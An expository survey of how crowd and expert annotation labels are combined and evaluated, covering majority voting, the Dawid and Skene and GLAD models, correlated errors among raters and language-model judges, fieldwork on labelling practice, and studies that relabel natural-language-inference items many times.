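Suppose three raters each label 80% of comments correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, rising to 94.2% with five such raters. For three raters of accuracy p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority approaches certainty as a group grows, provided that its members vote independently and are each right more than half the time. If they are each right less than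 half the time, the majority is less accurate than a single rater. For example, the majority of three raters who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

If three raters always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no more accurate than one rater. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models, analyses raters whose errors are only partly correlated. In its model, the errors are correlated because items vary in how likely raters are to get them right. The paper proves that if each rater has accuracy p, the accuracy of a three-way majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. For raters who are 80% accurate, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 85.1%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 81.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points better than a single rater.

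Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determined whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong about once in 67 questions.

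A panel of k raters whose errors have an average correlation of φ is worth roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. The average correlation on the main data set was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The models' majority matched the majority of 100 human labels on 72.0% of items, whereas independent votes would have matched it on about 94%. Human raters also share errors. Treating them as interchangeable, Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the data set.

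### The Dawid and Skene model

A majority vote also counts a careless rater as heavily as a careful one. Votes could be weighted by each rater's accuracy, but measuring accuracy directly requires an answer key, and projects that need raters don't have a complete one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate error rates without an answer key. They were concerned with patient records, in which several doctors might take the same patient's history and write down different answers.

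Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each possible label has a prevalence, the share of items for which it is true. Each rater has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For a yes-or-no question, the rater's chances of saying yes when the truth is yes and when the truth is no determine the whole table.

If the prevalence and the tables are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer. Suppose one rater is 90% accurate and says yes, two others are 60% accurate and say no, and both answers are equally likely beforehand:

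- If the truth is yes, the probability of these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.
- The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8.

The model's answer is yes, although most raters said no. The 90% accurate rater's yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, while each no from a 60% accurate rater divides them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. It would take six of these less accurate raters to outvote the accurate one.

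In practice, nobody knows the tables in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate them together with the labels, by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the share of raters who chose each option.
2. Treat the guess as correct and estimate the prevalence and each rater's table from it. An item that is "yes" with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a yes item and 0.2 of a no item, so a rater who answered no has made 0.8 of a mistake.
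3. Use the new tables and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before. The algorithm can still settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters.

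Raters' accuracy can be measured without an answer key, using how often they agree with each other. Suppose the same three raters err independently and equally often on both kinds of item. Two raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The 90% rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the two 60% raters agree with each other on only 52%. Someone who knew only these three agreement rates could solve the equations and recover accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

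The equations have another solution, in which the accuracies are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 and every true label is reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that the labels fit both solutions equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption, such as that a particular rater is better than chance. Starting from the majority vote usually builds in such an assumption. Even with that assumption, two raters are not enough, because they provide one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used this statistical model to combine labels from two language models, took its starting values from 400 human labels.

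*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) explains why a table is more useful than a single accuracy figure. A spammer who says yes to 90% of items, whatever the truth, has no effect on the result, because a yes from that rater is equally likely whether the true answer is yes or no. A rater who says yes too readily can still be informative, since a no from that person is stronger evidence. Even a rater who is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one once the model has estimated that rater's table, although the method fails if too many raters do this.

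Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per example. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as conventional labels from trained annotators. For most examples, the model assigned a high probability to one meaning, even for words that the trained annotators had often disagreed on. These probabilities depend on the assumption that the crowd workers' mistakes were independent.

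### Item difficulty

Dawid and Skene's model gives a rater the same error rates on every item with the same true label, however hard the item is. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), added difficulty. In their model, called GLAD, the probability that rater i labels item j correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

where αᵢ is the rater's skill and βⱼ, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 62% of the time when β is 0.25. A skill of 0 means guessing, and a negative skill means tending to give the opposite of the right answer. The fitting procedure again alternates, this time between the labels on one side and skill and difficulty on the other.

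Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half of them hard, with 50 raters. All the raters labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4%, and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but the results make sense only if it was reversed. The majority would almost never be wrong with 48 good raters and two bad ones, but would be wrong on about 10% of the images with two good and 48 bad.

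They also asked 20 crowd workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs were Duchenne smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes that polite smiles do not. GLAD agreed with two certified experts on 125 photographs, compared with 115 for majority voting. Answering "not Duchenne" every time would have agreed with them on 102, so the improvement is useful, but the task remained hard.

GLAD's formula never gives a rater with positive skill an accuracy below 50%, however hard the item. The model can therefore describe an item that reduces raters to guessing, but not one that misleads most of the good ones. "Well done, genius" could be a misleading item if raters cannot see the comment above it and most of them take it as praise. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also models how easily raters can guess an item's label and how sharply the item separates good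 raters from bad ones. It calls the inferred label a consensus category, a more modest term than "true label".

### Why a shared mistake can look like the truth

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another once the true label is fixed. GLAD assumes the same once the item's difficulty is also fixed. This assumption justifies multiplying the raters' probabilities together and treating agreement as evidence of accuracy. It is demanding because, as *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains, it essentially requires that errors come from slips or inattention and not from biases related to the content. It fails, for example, when raters all miss a particular kind of sarcasm.

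These estimates can be wrong when raters make the same mistakes. In a variant of the earlier example, the two 60% raters learn from the same misleading guide and always give the same label. The 90% rater still agrees with each of them on 58% of items, but they now agree with each other on every item. The same equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for those two raters and 58% for the best rater.

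If yes and no are equally common, a pair that is always right and a third rater who is right 58% of the time would produce exactly the same pattern of labels, so the algorithm is not at fault. More labels from the same three people would not help, nor would a better way of combining them. Only evidence from outside the labels, such as a biopsy or a set of items with known answers, can show which explanation is correct. GLAD can use such evidence by fixing the answers to the known items, which also improves its estimates of the raters' skill.

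The same problem arises with real raters. On the main data set in Kohli's study of nine language models, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of items, slightly worse than the majority vote's 72.0%. On another data set, the method scored 89.5% and the majority vote 88.7%, but the best single model scored 91.2%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used the method to estimate an upper limit on how much two models could agree on false claims, and warns that this limit can be lower than the false agreement measured with true labels.

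The models also assume a single true answer, and their estimate of it becomes more certain as labels accumulate. Suppose every rater is 70% accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand. A 7–3 split among ten raters gives odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, in favour of the majority answer. A 70–30 split among a hundred gives odds of (7/3)⁴⁰, which is more than 100 trillion to 1. The soft label is 0.7 in both cases. If the split reflects differing standards, the near-certainty in the larger group is an artefact of treating the minority's labels as errors.

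Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested Dawid and Skene's model on two data sets in which many people had rated the same material as safe or unsafe. The model assigned more than 99% probability to one answer for 92% of items in one data set and 98% in the other. It estimated that raters recognised safe items only 50% to 61% of the time, little better than guessing. Kohli attributes this to the model treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence. But Kohli judged the model by how well it reproduced the full panel's vote shares, which it was not designed to do, and acknowledges that the experiment does not show that those shares are objectively correct.

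Inferred labels are also a risky basis for scoring a classifier. Resnick, Kong and colleagues, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give an example in which 90% of the labels are correct. A perfect classifier would score 90% against them, but so would one that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated every mistake in the labels and made an equal number of its own. Estimating the raters' error rates would not distinguish the two classifiers, because those rates don't show whether a classifier shares the raters' errors.

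Resnick and colleagues conclude that scoring a classifier against a majority label is justified only if each item has an objective answer and a mistake does equal harm whether the item is obvious or borderline. Otherwise, they recommend scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores. They also show that, even when both conditions hold, a single rater's labels can rank two classifiers correctly while the majority label of a three-person panel ranks them in the wrong order.

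### Item, rater and occasion

A table of error rates shows how often a rater is wrong but not why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, approach the causes by treating labelling as a form of measurement, as survey researchers do with answers to questionnaires. Someone who watched three hours of television a day might report two hours in one interview and four in the next. Each answer is the true value plus an error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item instead of the person answering:

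Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here Yᵢⱼₜ is the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t, μⱼ is the item's true label, and εᵢⱼₜ is the error. The error has three parts:

εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

- βⱼ is error due to the item, such as a blurred image or an ambiguous sentence. (In GLAD, β stands for how easy an item is.)
- ρᵢ is the rater's stable tendency. Someone who knows little medicine may wrongly reject a true claim about vitamin D every time they see it.
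- σᵢⱼₜ belongs to the occasion. A tired rater may get wrong today what they got right yesterday.

Labels are categories, so Chew and colleagues add these terms on a hidden scale and convert the total into a probability of giving the correct label. With the logistic curve, a total of 2 means an 88% chance of being right. A hard item that lowers this total by 1.5 reduces the chance to 62%, and a weak rater who lowers it by 1 reduces the chance to 73%. When a weak rater labels a hard item, the total is −0.5 and the chance is 38%.

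If an item leads every rater to the same wrong answer, the model cannot distinguish that answer from the true one. Both μⱼ and βⱼ depend only on the item, so only their sum can be estimated from the ratings. Classifying a label as an error still requires a standard of correctness, and Chew and colleagues use the raters' consensus.

They then extend the model to cases in which raters disagree about what the right label is. Each rater has an individual truth for each item:

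μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The shared interpretation is still μⱼ, and δᵢⱼ is the rater's stable departure from it. The observed label depends on this individual truth and on the same three sources of error:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here f stands for whatever process turns these quantities into a category. If Ana thinks sarcasm towards strangers is offensive and Ben does not, the difference belongs in δ. If both think it is offensive but Ben keeps failing to notice it, the difference belongs in ρ, and Ben's labels are wrong by his own standard.

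Under this definition, a label is an error if the rater rejects it on a second look. This is close to the everyday idea of a mistake, but it will miss some errors, since a rater who overlooks the sarcasm twice will endorse the wrong label. If each rater labels each item only once, nobody can tell whether a disagreement reflects a lasting difference of interpretation or a temporary lapse.

To test which version suits a task, Chew and colleagues use data in which raters explain their labels and later judge whether their own and one another's labels and explanations make sense. They model the probability that judge k accepts rater i's label for item j:

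logit P(accept) = a + rater i + judge k + item j + pair (i, k)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a is a baseline. The other terms are adjustments for the person who gave the label, the person judging it, the item, and the particular combination of rater and judge. The test compares how much each kind of adjustment varies:

- If items vary far more than people do, some items are hard for everyone, which fits a single shared truth.
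- If people and pairs vary more, acceptance depends on who is judging whom, which fits individual truths.

Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to fall somewhere in between. They read their own trial on natural language inference as favouring individual truths, but say the test provides evidence rather than proof. Two people may accept each other's labels because they share a point of view, but also because they use the same faulty shortcut or had the same training. Specialists may accept one another's labels and reject those of novices because they know more, not because their values differ.

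### When majorities contradict each other

A project that decides to combine its raters' answers must also decide which answers to combine. Suppose a platform's rule is broken only if a comment is insulting and aimed at a group. Three raters apply the rule without any slip in logic:

| Rater | Insulting? | Aimed at a group? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
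| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three raters say that the comment is insulting, and two say that it is aimed at a group. The majority answers on these features imply a violation, but two raters conclude that there is none. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because the same thing can happen when a panel of judges votes on the elements of a case and then on the verdict.

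More conditions widen the gap. If 80% of raters think that each of a rule's three conditions is met, as few as 40% may think that all three are, because a different fifth of raters may reject each one. Voting rules other than simple majority also have this problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts all voters equally and treats every question the same way.

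Whether one of the two verdicts is better depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose each feature is a matter of fact and is equally likely to be present or absent, and the raters judge each one independently with 80% accuracy. Two yeses and a no then make each feature 80% likely, so the probability of a violation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Based on the three final verdicts alone, it would be 0.24. The answers about the features are better evidence here because the final verdicts leave out rater B's yes to "insulting" and rater C's yes to "aimed at a group".

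If the raters instead have different standards for what counts as an insult, these probabilities do not apply. The platform then has to choose between following the group's view of each feature and its view of the whole comment. It can work out either result later if it records the raters' answers about both features, whereas their verdicts alone give only the group's view of the whole comment.

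## Fieldwork and interviews on how labels are made

Dawid and Skene's model starts from a finished table of labels, so it can estimate that a rater says yes too readily, but not that the rater was rushed, misread a translated word or feared losing pay. To learn about such causes, researchers have spent time in laboratories, hospitals and annotation centres and interviewed those who commission labels and those who assign them.

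### Building a reference set in a laboratory

The sociologist Florian Jaton followed computer scientists who were designing an algorithm for saliency detection, the task of finding the part of a picture that draws people's attention. They had no existing list of right answers that suited their problem. According to *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (Högberg et al., 2025), Jaton's 2017 account showed that such answers have to be constructed to fit the algorithm's task, and that constructing them defines both what the algorithm receives and what it should produce. Högberg and colleagues drew partly on this study for their idea that people construct ground truth.

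Jaton later studied a project on personalised cancer immunotherapy. The measurements behind its reference set followed no settled protocol, so other researchers could dispute the set. The project's researchers kept using it because it was robust enough for building particular tools. Jaton concludes that ground-truth data sets are "limited, arbitrary, and socio-culturally oriented". "Arbitrary" seems too strong. The fieldwork shows that people could have chosen differently but had reasons for their choices, and the immunotherapy set had to meet certain quality standards.

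### Five tools in a radiology department

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the radiology department of one large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 while it considered five AI tools. They observed 31 meetings, held 22 interviews and studied 23 managers, most of whom also read scans. One tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, one outlined brain tumours, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The other two assessed mammograms and breast ultrasounds.

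All the tools had good published scores. The mammogram tool, for example, had an AUC of 0.93, 0.11 higher than that of radiologists. The managers checked who had supplied the labels and how experienced they were, then ran their own pilot studies, mostly using labels from the hospital's radiologists. The results were disappointing. One manager called the tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

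The managers then compared how the labels had been made with how they themselves worked. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the difference as one between know-what, the conclusions an expert can write down, and know-how, the practices the expert uses to reach them. Radiologists compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards not doing so as malpractice. But the radiologists who read mammograms for the tool's developers saw only the current image, because the developers wanted people and software to judge the same input. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images and did not use the patient's clinical details.

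The hospital's own labels were also uncertain. When the managers projected one of their reference tumour outlines onto a screen, they could not agree where the tumour's borders should be, because the field has several standards that give different results. A manager working on the bone-age tool admitted not knowing how consistent the department's experts were. For the chest tool, the managers switched the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue.

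The study gives good evidence that the labels left out know-how, but not that this caused the poor results. The tumour tool's developers had used cleaner images than the hospital's, and this difference could have lowered the tool's performance however the labels were made. For the mammogram tool, Lebovitz and colleagues list biopsy results as the developers' ground truth, so the missing earlier scans may have put the radiologists at a disadvantage in the comparison without affecting the labels.

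The department still went ahead with three of the tools. Managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve it, and they could tolerate errors in sorting chest X-rays because a radiologist would read every image anyway. The two breast tools stalled, even though a biopsy can often show whether a breast lesion is cancer. In most of the pilot cases, the managers had relied on one radiologist's judgement instead of a biopsy, so they often could not tell whether the tool or the radiologist was right when the two disagreed.

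### Developers who doubt their own labels

Högberg interviewed 15 researchers and doctoral students who were developing medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, and in six cases also observed work in their laboratories. Many of them knew that their labels were imperfect. One was training a model to find anomalies in ultrasound images, using labels from a medical register. When the register mentions no anomaly, the sonographer may have missed one or failed to record it. The developer said that one has to assume the register is correct. Another developer pointed out that doctors use perhaps a hundred of the thousands of available diagnosis codes.

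The developers dealt with these doubts by deciding which sources to trust. A team predicting breast cancer preferred labels from university hospitals, citing research in which one hospital's judgements were, in an extreme case, four times as accurate as another's. The team also gave more weight to a patient's outcome after five years than to the radiologist's reading on the day of the scan. Both choices probably improve the labels, but relying on a few hospitals can leave the model with too narrow a range of images. Another developer, who had images from only one hospital, worried that the model would learn to recognise tumours only in images from one manufacturer's equipment.

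Better sources can also take a lot of time. In one project, neurologists painted the regions of the brain on each slice of a scan, and a single brain could take a whole day. Some developers therefore hoped to use synthetic data, generated by a computer to resemble real records. One argued that its flaws would hardly matter because the existing ground truth was "muddy anyway". Another objected that synthetic data could not contain an anomaly that nobody yet knew about.

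A third concern was that a machine trained on doctors' labels could never be better than the doctors. This is true of mistakes that doctors share, but scattered mistakes limit the machine less because they can partly cancel out over many examples.

### Minority opinions and noise

Kapania and Taylor (2023), in *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44 about the diversity of the people who label their data. The practitioners had nuanced ideas about diversity but rarely planned their data collection around it, which they blamed on operational barriers. Fleisig and colleagues report that practitioners in the same research could not distinguish minority opinions from "noise", meaning labels that departed from the instructions. They tended to treat variety among raters as a bias to correct, and attributed it to poor work or even a poor work ethic.

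Part of the problem is that a lone dissenting label does not show why the rater chose it. To find out, the project would have to ask that rater for a reason or a second label, and pay for the extra time. Dropping the label is cheaper and also raises measured agreement.

Fieldwork can sometimes show why labellers gave labels that look wrong. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study by Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada of image labellers in Venezuela, whose apparent errors arose because some category names covered a slightly different set of objects in Spanish translation than in the original English. The labellers had applied the words correctly as they understood them, so a better translation would have helped more than replacing the labellers.

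### Guidelines, pay and the cost of dissent

*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper that draws on other researchers' fieldwork, argues that raters seldom have a channel for questioning the labels they are told to apply. The client who pays for the project therefore decides what the categories mean. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, in which more than half wanted more context about their tasks and over two-thirds thought that knowing a task's purpose would help them.

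*Whose AI Dream?* (2022) compares interviews with raters to interviews with industry experts and people who commission data. It identifies clients' pursuit of near-perfect data as a possible cause of questionable practices in hiring and quality control. At least seven of the raters had engineering or technology qualifications, although Smart and colleagues note that the industry treats labelling as unskilled work.

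Low and uncertain pay gives raters a reason to hide disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on labelling, reports that the threat of non-payment leads raters in poorer countries to guess "what the requester wants" instead of giving their own view. Time pressure pushes them towards safe, generic answers. Crowd workers also lose about a third of their time to unpaid tasks such as searching for work. Some women in South Asia label data in secret, on cheap devices, because their families disapprove of the work.

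Pay can affect how an honest rater labels. Suppose a platform pays five cents for a label, but only if it matches the majority. Ana finds a comment offensive but thinks there is an 80% chance that most raters will not. Labelling it "offensive" would earn her one cent on average, while "not offensive" would earn four. If other raters reason the same way, their agreement will rise even though their opinions have not changed. Their labels will also no longer be independent, because they are all guessing the majority view, so Dawid and Skene's method could overestimate their accuracy.

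Few platforms pay by such a crude rule, but test questions with fixed answers create a similar incentive, because a rater who gets too many "wrong" loses the work. The evidence about penalties is also less direct than some accounts suggest. Munir and colleagues, for example, describe women on ride-hailing and delivery platforms who put up with harassment to protect their ratings, but they include these women as a comparison, not as evidence about raters.

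### A review of 346 papers

Munir and colleagues searched seven conferences on machine learning, language technology, human–computer interaction and the ethics of AI for papers published between 2020 and 2025. They found 30,897 records, reduced them to about 3,000 with a keyword search, and kept 489 after reading titles and abstracts. Reading the full texts left 346, and the totals for the seven conferences do add up to that number. (The count after the keyword search is off by one: the review prints 3,043, but its figures for the conferences add up to 3,042, which is also the number in the abstract of an earlier version, *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation*.)

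More than half of the 346 papers (187) came from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on human–computer interaction and cooperative work. Only 18 came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where the team applied a stricter filter. Most of the papers (252) focused on rich Western countries, and 35 focused on poorer or non-Western ones. Ninety-nine papers were mainly about subjective judgements such as toxicity and sentiment.

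Beyond these counts, the review's main argument is an interpretation of the literature. Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting suppresses minority views, that agreement coefficients give projects an incentive to remove dissenters, and that statistical models treat cultural differences as errors. They reached these conclusions through thematic analysis, in which three researchers read the papers and grouped the findings into themes. Their research questions already referred to the "algorithmic erasure" of nuance, and their search terms included "epistemic justice" and "invisible work" as well as neutral phrases such as "ground truth".

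The support for individual themes is also narrower than the total of 346 might suggest. The review lists 21 papers in support of its theme on majority voting as discrimination and 22 for the one on working conditions, but does not weigh them against the papers that found no such problem. The argument is most convincing for tasks like rating offensiveness, where careful people can hold different standards. It is weaker for the medical and image-labelling papers in the same collection, since two radiologists who disagree about whether a tumour is present cannot both be right.

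The reviewers themselves used a majority rule. A paper passed the first screening if at least two of three readers voted for it, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. This was reasonable because they had to include or exclude each paper, just as a platform has to keep or delete a comment.

### Language models in the rater's work

Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to people checking labels suggested by a model. They argue that raters are more likely to accept a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it, and that once a data set has millions of items, people can only check a sample. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports interviews with ten people in late 2025. The interviewers asked who had labelled the data in each project, and their examples of possible answers included AI as well as experts, trained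 annotators and crowd workers.

In such projects, the people in charge know that a model was involved. They may not know when a rater pastes comments into a chatbot and copies its answers. The data set will then record the model's output as a human judgement. Payment per item rewards this shortcut, and test questions will not expose it if the chatbot answers them correctly. Raters who consult the same model will share its mistakes. Interviews are a poor way to find out how common the practice is, because raters who admit to it may lose their jobs.

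### From a pressure to a changed label

It is also hard to learn from fieldwork how often any of these pressures changes a label, partly because of how researchers get access. For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a researcher spent 160 hours at two annotation centres run by the same organisation, and the team interviewed nine senior staff. The researchers needed permission from headquarters, and senior managers helped them choose the five projects they followed. Raters may work more carefully, or complain less, in front of a visitor their employer has let in.

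Interviews away from the workplace avoid that problem, but the people interviewed may not be typical raters. All ten interviewees for *Data Annotation as Measurement* had worked as raters, but nine had also managed labelling projects, so their experience may differ from that of someone who labels comments for a few cents each.

Even a frank rater could not say which of the thousands of labels they made last week would have been different with better pay or another ten seconds per item. To measure the effect of pay or time, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to different pay rates or deadlines, give them the same items, and compare their labels.

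## Studies that label the same items many times

Researchers can test a label by collecting it again. With labels from many people, they can see whether disagreement about an item fades as labels accumulate or settles into a stable split. They can also have the same person label the item twice to see how much of the disagreement comes from individual inconsistency.

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference. Raters assume that one sentence, the premise, is true and label another, the hypothesis, as entailment (it is true), contradiction (it is false) or neutral (it could be either). In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three of the original five raters chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the data set recorded entailment. *What Can We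 Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports labels from 100 more people, of whom 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. Both labels make sense, because parachutes usually bring people down safely, but someone gliding for fun is not escaping from anything.

### Splits that come back with new raters

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 500 pairs of sentences from five data sets and showed each pair to 50 raters, who used a slider to indicate how likely the hypothesis was. The researchers removed 14 people whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's, and others who gave too few usable answers. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each.

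For each pair, they set ten labels aside and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, which they expected if raters scatter around one true answer. The other could use several bell curves, one for each cluster of answers. The extra clusters usually helped to predict the ten labels held back, which they would not have done if they were accidents. Most pairs needed only one curve, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Raters of one pair, for example, disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

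A better fit with two curves does not always mean that opinion is split. If answers pile up at one end of the slider and tail off towards the middle, two bell curves may describe them better than one, even though everyone leans the same way. However, removing people who disagreed with the rest may have hidden some real splits.

Missing context could also explain the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with new pairs, made by swapping one word in a Wikipedia sentence. Raters saw either the two words alone, the two sentences, or the second sentence with a whole paragraph as its premise. The variance of their answers rose with more context, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are harder to read carefully, which could account for some of the rise. But carelessness should scatter answers without forming clusters, and the evidence of clusters was stronger for sentences than for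 single words, though paragraphs did not strengthen it further. Context could still help when it resolves an ambiguity. A paragraph about a canal gives raters more to interpret, but seeing the parent comment could settle how "Well done, genius" was meant.

Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of the 4,645 items in a data set called ChaosNLI. Two inference data sets, SNLI and MNLI, supplied 3,113 of the items. The other 1,532 came from a related task, in which raters choose the more likely explanation of how a story got from its beginning to its end. To screen out careless raters, they used control items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had given the same answer. About 40% of applicants failed the entry test for SNLI and MNLI.

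They then recruited a separate panel to give another 100 labels to each of 200 items from each data set. The two panels' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. The shares of each label were also similar. On a scale where 0 means identical shares and 1 means no overlap, the average distance between the panels was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI. Assigning equal shares to every label would have given distances of 0.38 and 0.30. Careless clicking alone could not produce splits that vary from item to item and recur with different people, but a misreading shared by many people could.

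The original labels held up less well. The majority label from 100 annotators differed from the original majority of five on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which the original vote was three to two. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 items each. The chosen items are still a poor test, because a model could match the original labels as often as the majority of 100 people does without answering as they do. On MNLI, the new majority matched the original label only 66% of the time, while the best language models of 2020 matched it 67% of the time.

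### How often a small panel picks the minority answer

Some of those reversals are sampling error. Suppose 70% of the people who might rate an item would choose neutral and 30% would choose entailment. A panel of five records entailment if at least three of its members choose it:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.132
- exactly four: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.028
- all five: 0.3⁵ = 0.002

The total is 0.163, so the panel records the minority answer 16% of the time, even if no one makes a mistake. The table gives this probability for other splits and panel sizes.

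| Split in the population | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 10% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70–30 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| 60–40 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |

The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, but here the panel is trying to find the more common opinion, which may not be the correct one.

Large data sets also contain some extreme flukes. In another SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters chose entailment, but 93 of the later 100 chose neutral. If 7% of people would choose entailment, exactly three raters in a panel of five will choose it only 0.3% of the time. That still gives about 30 flukes in every 10,000 such items, and selecting items with three-to-two votes would include all 30.

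Soft labels need even more raters. If the true share is 70%, the observed share has a standard error of about 20 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. Even the parachute item's 50–50 split is compatible with a true share from about 40% to 60%.

Collecting more labels per item makes the merged label more repeatable, but it doesn't make raters agree more. When raters split 70–30 on an item, two chosen at random agree 58% of the time, however many raters there are. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, therefore measures repeatability separately from agreement. It divides the labels at random into two halves, checks how often both halves put an item in the same class, and averages the result over 1,000 divisions.

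### Asking the same rater again

Different panels can split the same way on an item even if their members would change their answers when asked again. If everyone answered the parachute item by tossing a coin, each new panel would also divide about 50–50. To rule this out, researchers have to ask the same people again.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard method for measuring how consistently a rater labels the same items, in which raters label some items again after a delay. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, called this consistency "stability" and distinguished it from reproducibility (agreement between raters) and accuracy (agreement with a given standard). The method takes time and money, and the extra work can make raters tired and careless.

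Raters can be much more consistent with themselves than with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged on a five-point scale how similar two responses were. When they rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. But Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The comparison is rough, because two people choosing at random from five points would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

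*Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports even higher consistency from a single rater, its author, who labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the author's choices matched the earlier ones more than 99% of the time. The paper notes that another person might have labelled the phrases differently, and that repeated formulas are the easiest to label consistently.

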